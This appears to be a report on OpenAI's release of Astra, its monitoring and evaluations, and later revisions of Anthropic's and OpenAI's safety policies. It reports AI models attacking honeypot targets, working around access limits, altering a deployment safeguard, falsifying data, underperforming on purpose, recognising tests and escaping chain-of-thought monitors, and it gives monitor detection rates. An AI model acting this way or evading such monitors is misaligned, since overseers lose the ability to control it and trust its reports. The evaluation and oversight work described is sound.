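The new monitoring has several stages. Simple classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored work, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

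OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to about an hour after the system first detects a problem. That is far less than the week OpenAI took to discover the Hugging Face breach, but it may be long enough for a fast agent to do damage.

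New versions of Astra also had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them. A poor result can block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Each version that passed was restricted for a period before becoming widely available to staff as a coding agent. Before the largest training run, OpenAI looked for evidence of aligned behavior in smaller runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources toward safety.

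OpenAI described these conditions in general terms and did not specify what would count as meeting them. When it restarted the large run on August 28, it said the new requirements were in place, but outsiders could not judge by what margin it had met them.

For the release, OpenAI added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The system can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be acting outside the user's instructions. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes, because it runs alongside the model's work. The system also cannot automatically stop some requests from outside developers, because the interface they use does not link one request to the next.

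The public version of Astra could review and patch code, but it refused to write demonstration exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of such requests under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the program for vetted defenders. OpenAI planned to expand the program only in the weeks after launch, so defenders had to wait for that access.

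### The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 56% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehavior in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

The gap in refusal rates is much too large to be chance. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals are 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. But OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which is some evidence that Astra learned more than how to recognize particular attacks.

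Astra still failed on about one request in 12, and a real attacker can keep trying. But the test covered only the model's own refusals, and customers also face separate filters. Four outside companies attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then took steps to block them.

The second test in the table is a "honeypot" based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid another copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that system in more than half of the attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly 1.3% of the time.

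OpenAI's published rates for Sol range from 48% to almost 60%, probably because it used different versions or settings of the test. Astra scored zero each time. But the honeypot used only two planted services, in a narrow kind of hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards turned off. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

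Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, called the drop to zero a sign of "whack-a-mole" in comments quoted by the AI publication Transformer. He meant that OpenAI suppresses particular bad behaviors without changing the motives behind them. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these, although its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in general.

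Astra's perfect record on the honeypot did not carry over to a similar test by UK AISI, which supports Greenblatt's doubt about the zero. UK AISI simulated difficult cyber evaluations in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 attempts (12%), including by attacking outside software projects. Instructions that ruled out internet access more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500.

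The other two results in the table suggest a real but incomplete improvement. OpenAI built the test of warnings after it finished training Astra, and drew the coding tasks from its employees' past work. In one simulated task, Astra took a password-like key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it changed a safeguard that had blocked it from deploying unreviewed code.

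All of these results are weaker evidence if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, and the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In UK AISI's tests, by contrast, Astra may have been more willing to break rules than it would be in reality, because it often suspected that the environment was a simulation.

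### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that this reasoning had become much less useful as evidence with Astra. The model wrote less, often left out what a monitor would need to see, and had far more control over what it wrote. When told to follow an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

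UK AISI estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve half of the math problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the equivalent time was under four minutes. UK AISI cautioned that Astra's result might be too high if the model had already seen some of the problems. It did not test whether Astra could escape a monitor.

Monitors that also see a model's actions do better. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out secret sabotage, a sensitive monitor with a full view caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alert. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the main risk comes from harmful tasks simple enough to need little written reasoning.

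Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and they do not show that Astra would do so unprompted. But OpenAI also judged that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra trying to underperform in secret.

OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that alignment is the main protection against harmful behavior and monitoring an additional one. This argument is partly circular, because the case for Astra's alignment relies on tests that the model often recognizes as tests, and monitoring is supposed to catch the problems those tests miss. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline and that monitoring of this kind had no good substitute.

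The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train Astra to disguise its reasoning, and doubts that a change in the model's design was responsible. The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions the second point because Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth.

Pachocki promised at the launch that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell below a certain level. OpenAI has not published that level. Transformer points out that it is unclear why OpenAI's reduced ability to monitor Astra did not already fall below it.

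### Deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately does badly on a test can look less dangerous than it is, and one that deliberately does poor safety research can slow that research while appearing to help. To test whether its monitors would detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

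The first stage of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on these questions, even with access to the models' actions. An intentional wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. On software tasks, this stage caught less than half of Astra's underperformance, and only about 2% when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

OpenAI had to ask for this behavior, so the results do not show that Astra underperforms on its own. But Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that the model was sabotaging its own work on safety tasks it disliked. Outside testers found little sign of this before the release. UK AISI saw no sabotage when Astra helped with simulated safety research. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Both organizations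 cautioned that the model might behave differently outside a test.

The monitoring results matter because OpenAI had to guard against both hackers and misaligned behavior by the model, and its monitors were meant to catch what alignment training missed. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, and a model that deliberately did this work poorly could leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain later models.

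### Reactions to the pause and the release

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for other companies. In her view, developers need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, but they don't need a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

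Freedman also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Keeping researchers may therefore have been a business reason for OpenAI to slow down, though it may also have had a reason to hurry because it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last and how thorough they would be.

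Anthropic did not pause as OpenAI had. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, because they prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause.

Anthropic's record only partly supports this. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection, although they did not break out of a test environment as OpenAI's had. The August report also disclosed that some of Anthropic's agents had run unmonitored on a sensitive computing cluster. These incidents show that Anthropic's safeguards had gaps, but they do not prove that it needed to stop training.

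Transformer praised OpenAI for publishing so many unflattering results but called the launch irresponsible. It argued that OpenAI knew its best evidence of alignment was questionable and had lost some of its ability to investigate another incident. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

OpenAI itself wrote the definition of Critical, decided when Astra met it, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It did not list the safeguards it would require at Critical until Astra made them necessary. The outside testers, UK AISI, Apollo and Irregular, could report problems but, as with earlier models, could not block the release.

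In OpenAI's favor, it twice chose the more alarming of two plausible descriptions of Astra's abilities, on August 7 and September 1. Those choices brought extra costs and unwelcome attention. But the judgement with the most money at stake was whether the safeguards were good enough to sell the model, and OpenAI announced that judgement in the same post that first declared Astra Critical.

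## How the policies were rewritten around the crossings

While OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, it was rewriting the framework that governed the release. Anthropic had amended its policy eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and it replaced most of the policy in February 2026. A company that can amend its own conditional safety policy can avoid being stopped by it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. It does not have to give advance notice, so outsiders may not learn of a change until it is in force.

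Some amendments were unavoidable because the companies wrote their first policies before the most dangerous models existed. A change shortly before a release is more suspicious if it removes a requirement the company was about to face, though the timing alone does not prove evasion.

### Changes before the first crossings

| Date and policy | Earlier rule | New rule | Distance from a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
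| October 15, 2024: Anthropic, version 2.0 | Run tests fixed in advance, with a full round every three months | Argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough below the threshold, with a full round every six months | Seven months before Claude Opus 4 |
| March 31, 2025: Anthropic, version 2.1 | Define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | Reconsider every threshold after each upgrade of safeguards | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 |
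| April 15, 2025: OpenAI, version 2 | Release only models that score medium or below with mitigations in place | Release High models once safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | About three months before ChatGPT agent |
| May 14, 2025: Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |

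In October 2024, Anthropic also dropped a safety buffer, which had required its tests to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a further sixfold scale-up. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. Its methods could not predict future abilities precisely enough to meet the old requirement.

The March 2025 change dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on which version of the policy is applied, because it removed the commitment only seven weeks before launching Opus 4.

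Anthropic kept part of its promise. In version 2.1, it described the next biological threshold as substantial help to moderately resourced state programs, and it later checked Opus 4 against that description. But as GovAI notes, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. Writing requirements early matters because the company does not yet know how long they will delay a model it wants to sell.

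The May 2025 change altered only a footnote, and Anthropic called it minor. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft. It also thought the number of employees who could steal the weights was too small to affect the risk significantly. For AI R&D-4, its main concern was sabotage by the model itself.

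This reasoning has a gap, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a model without safeguards. The amendment also meant Anthropic did not have to claim, eight days later, that its security could stop most sophisticated insiders. It is unclear whether the company could have met the earlier standard.

In September 2025, the month after its first CBRN alert, Google DeepMind also narrowed its definition of the critical capability level that the alert concerned.

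### What OpenAI removed in 2025

OpenAI set five conditions for the abilities its new framework would track most closely. The harm an ability could cause had to be plausible, severe, not already possible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The ability also had to be measurable.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached Critical for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI later decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and removed it from the framework. It said it would handle the risk through product rules, such as a ban on using its models for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

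In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument for not tracking persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society would have to respond to many of the problems of AI persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking them.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It argued that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialized equipment.

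The rewrite strengthened the framework in one respect, by giving more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. Stein-Perlman welcomed this change in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noting that the old version had covered the subject in "one extremely frustrating sentence", but he still considered the new version "totally inadequate" on misalignment.

### Exceptions for competitors

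In every version of these policies, the companies had to address what would happen if one company was careful and another was not. Their answers changed considerably.

| Policy | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, and will press the US government to act |
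| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, but must announce this, stay more protective than the other developer and not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety | Anthropic must delay highly capable models as needed to meet the same kind of standard |

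In 2024, Anthropic made the exception to its safeguard requirements much easier to use. Anthropic no longer had to face an emergency or a bad actor to use it, only a competitor with weaker safeguards. It put the exception in a footnote, while the main text still presented the safeguards as firm requirements.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter because it has to confirm the other company's release, whereas Anthropic could act when a competitor was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also stay "more protective" than the other company, but that is easy if the other company's safeguards are very weak. The main constraint is therefore that overall risk must not rise, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

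GovAI points out that Anthropic's earlier policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not keep up. The 2026 version begins with weaker promises, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

Neither of the 2026 conditions covers a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily hold back a model in the meantime.

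### What replaced the pause commitment

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. It removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks all leading developers should do, and states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

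| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the likeliest threats and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument about well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
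| Opportunities for AI systems to carry out high-stakes sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research that fits two years of AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that states, company insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

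Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendations for known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is widest for automated research, where it recommends controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive but does not promise to have them in place itself. Less than a year earlier, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

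Anthropic stopped defining future AI Safety Levels as lists of required controls, which it now considers "overly rigid". It says a developer should instead argue that its systems are safe, using whatever evidence and protections support the argument. This is more flexible, but Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

Version 3.0 also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, two weeks after Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 took effect, so the company did not have to decide whether that model could replace an entry-level researcher.

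Avoiding that decision made little difference to Anthropic in the short term, because it already had the required security and had promised to keep writing sabotage reports. The change at the next threshold mattered more. According to GovAI, the new automated research threshold is the one Anthropic had used for AI R&D-5. AI R&D-5 required ASL-4 security, which is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic also removed the policy's references to radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyber operations, without explaining why in the new document. Six weeks later, it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

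### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced fixed requirements for future models with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

It has completed some of them. By April 2026, it had launched the security research projects it planned and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the harder goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 1, 2027. It declared the goal complete on October 6, after its own comparison of an automated system with bounties that ran from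 April to September.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk, including any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model meets this description, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. System cards usually accompany a release, so without this requirement the public might learn about an internal model's dangers much later or not at all.

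Each report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution is small relative to that of competitors' models. If it uses that comparison to justify proceeding when industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

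But outside the two competitor conditions, no level of reported risk requires Anthropic to stop. Its leaders can decide that the benefits justify the risk.

### Anthropic's verdict on its first policy

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reviewed what it had hoped the original would achieve. It had wanted to force itself to build safeguards on time and to encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others of the danger, and that governments would help with the protections needed at higher levels.

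Anthropic considered the first two hopes largely fulfilled. The company had developed better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and had put the standard into practice at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

However, the thresholds persuaded few outsiders. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed one, but found its models in a "zone of ambiguity". Quick biological tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high, and an extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

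Precautionary designations could not solve this problem. Uncertainty is a good reason for a company to protect its own model, but a poor argument that competitors and governments must act too. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would start a wider response, but it could report only that it was unsure whether its models had crossed one.

Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the company concluded that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited the research organization RAND, whose SL5 security standard aims to stop the world's most capable attackers. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

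Anthropic's account of ASL-3 can also support keeping safeguards as a condition of release. The company built the ASL-3 safeguards because its policy required them before release, and it credits that requirement with speeding up the work. The new roadmap is meant to create the same pressure, but Anthropic can miss the roadmap's goals without delaying a model.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

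Peter Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected to how Anthropic applied its policy when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 of the policy led to a broader complaint that Anthropic had promised to pause if necessary and then withdrawn the promise as its models approached the harder thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. GovAI quotes him as saying that the biggest change in the new policy is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others dispute the word "implied" and think Anthropic's commitment was stronger than the company now suggests.

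The wording of the earlier policies supports the critics. In 2023, Anthropic explicitly committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, and most readers would have taken that as a promise. The exception for competitors made the promise conditional from the start, but after 2024 only a footnote explained how broad the exception was. GovAI reports the complaint that Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was, and agrees that the company failed to correct that impression.

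Anthropic's main defense is that a careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

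The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold, because that conclusion could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. If a report has no automatic consequence, its writers have less reason to understate the danger. But readers also can't be as confident that an alarming report will change anything.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI compare three choices that Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the third, and think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow.

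Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still have several concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and they doubt that a Risk Report would get the same attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the same transparency.

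They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They argue that if the problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is some evidence that Anthropic's defense was too pessimistic. OpenAI slowed its most important work without waiting for competitors to do the same, and still released Astra within a month. But a slowdown of a few weeks is much easier to survive than one that lasts until a company can protect its models from the most capable states.

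### Later versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic issued version 3.1 on April 2, 2026, five days before it announced Mythos Preview. Readers had noticed that the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic clarified that it meant AI systems improving twice as fast, and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

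The clarification still mattered, because Anthropic might already have been close to the threshold on the second reading, while the threshold it kept is much harder to reach. The median employee in its February survey had estimated a doubling in productivity, but such estimates are unreliable, and faster work by individuals does not necessarily double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic also stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not restore its 2023 obligation to pause under certain conditions.

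The next version, on April 29, increased the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in external reviews and required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. On May 26, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". It released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the following month.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The August Risk Report has separate entries for changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Readers who want to know whether Anthropic's models have become more dangerous therefore have to compare the threshold definitions as well as the results.

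In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had just shown how hard it is for outsiders to check the automated research threshold. The best evidence about a company's pace of research is often also what its competitors most want to know. METR had extensive access to the company and could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

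### OpenAI's new framework and safety cases

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, its highest threshold. It announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after it disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the threshold should require after it had become relevant. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company no longer thought the framework fit the systems it was building.

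On September 28, OpenAI published some of its new thinking in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is the kind of argument Google DeepMind wrote for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and aviation and nuclear power companies also rely on them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but considers a full safety case a goal it has not yet reached.

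Unlike an if-then commitment, this does not depend on a test showing that a model has reached a threshold. Every frontier training run of this kind would need a case. A company could no longer avoid making one by concluding that a model was slightly below the threshold, although it could still accept a weak argument.

According to 卜's Wallstreetcn article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a member of another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice president. Any one of them can veto the run.

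At OpenAI, training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all affected runs. Senior leaders in charge of training are responsible for the safety case and for responding to incidents, and OpenAI counts this in their performance reviews.

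Individual vetoes are a real change from the 2025 framework, under which leadership could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. But the guidelines give vetoes only to OpenAI's own leaders, though the company also wants auditors to have enough access to check the arguments. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

### Proposals for shared limits

By September, OpenAI was also arguing that its own rules were not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that companies should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet certain safety standards. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one on independent organizations that assess AI risks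 and another on standards for AI auditors. It had previously declined to endorse some of these bills.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, makes related proposals to track how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic planned to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation and describes the voluntary steps the company had taken toward them.

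These proposals respond to the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping the pause commitment. A company that slows down loses less if its competitors must slow down at the same point. But the companies would have to agree on where that point is, and someone would have to check that they had stopped.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed a series of shared checkpoints in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed. The post also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each checkpoint, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post. The first checkpoint would concern people's ability to monitor a model, which OpenAI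 had partly lost with Astra. OpenAI did not specify where that checkpoint would be or what evidence a company would need to pass it.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a checkpoint. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. At each point in a sample of text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

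Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called OpenAI's publication of its loss figures a valuable contribution and released Anthropic's own. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing development would have to address.

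Loss avoids some of the ambiguity of the biological thresholds, because a company can calculate it exactly without running a trial with novices. But it does not measure danger directly. It also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on loss while making its models much better at cyberattacks. Two companies' figures are comparable only if they test their models on the same text and measure the results the same way.

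## Did the commitments constrain the developers?

People who propose shared limits doubt that a company's own policy can constrain it. Supporters of conditional safety policies can answer that developers built their protections in time, so they rarely had to stop. Critics can reply that each company chose the threshold, the tests and the standard for its own safeguards, so the policies never blocked a launch.

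### The case that the policies worked

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the supporters' argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and that a company can write that condition into its policy. A developer that meets the condition early enough never has to pause, so on this view a launch with new safeguards is the intended result.

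Hubinger did not expect voluntary policies to be enough and wanted governments to make them mandatory. He also wanted developers of the most capable models to take a final test of whether they understood those models, and to be required to stop scaling if they failed.

Some readers later found the post too optimistic. In early 2025, one wrote that voluntary policies seemed unlikely to make companies pause until they were reasonably safe, but that similar rules in international regulation might. Another reader, commenting after an interview with Holden Karnofsky, thought Anthropic's practice was now "basically completely excluding a scaling pause from the picture".

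In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, Karnofsky lists three goals for such policies: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The policies could achieve all three goals without stopping a launch.

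His account is hard to reconcile with some of the earlier texts. A commenter on his LessWrong post pointed out that Karnofsky's 2024 definition included delaying development if necessary. The commenter thought it would be strange if that meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Karnofsky accepts that people could easily conclude that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

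### The case that they never bound

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best provisions of all twelve would score 54%, so each company could have promised much more by adopting provisions already in the others' policies.

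Most of the policies describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider", and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some thresholds also depend on competitors' models. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a Meta model could fall short of the threshold because a rival's model is equally dangerous. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the policies are more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account. However, they assessed documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

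In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve policy revisions at seven companies and recorded whether each commitment became stronger or weaker. The results for the companies that reported first crossings are below.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
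| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those are counted as changes, the share that weakened commitments falls to just under half.

When companies explained their revisions, readers could not fully identify 64% of the significant changes from the explanation alone. If a change counts as disclosed when the company at least mentioned the general kind of commitment involved, 30% were undisclosed. Changes that weakened commitments were harder to identify than those that strengthened them. Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's policy, and no second person checked it independently. Other Claude models reached similar overall results on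 a sample.

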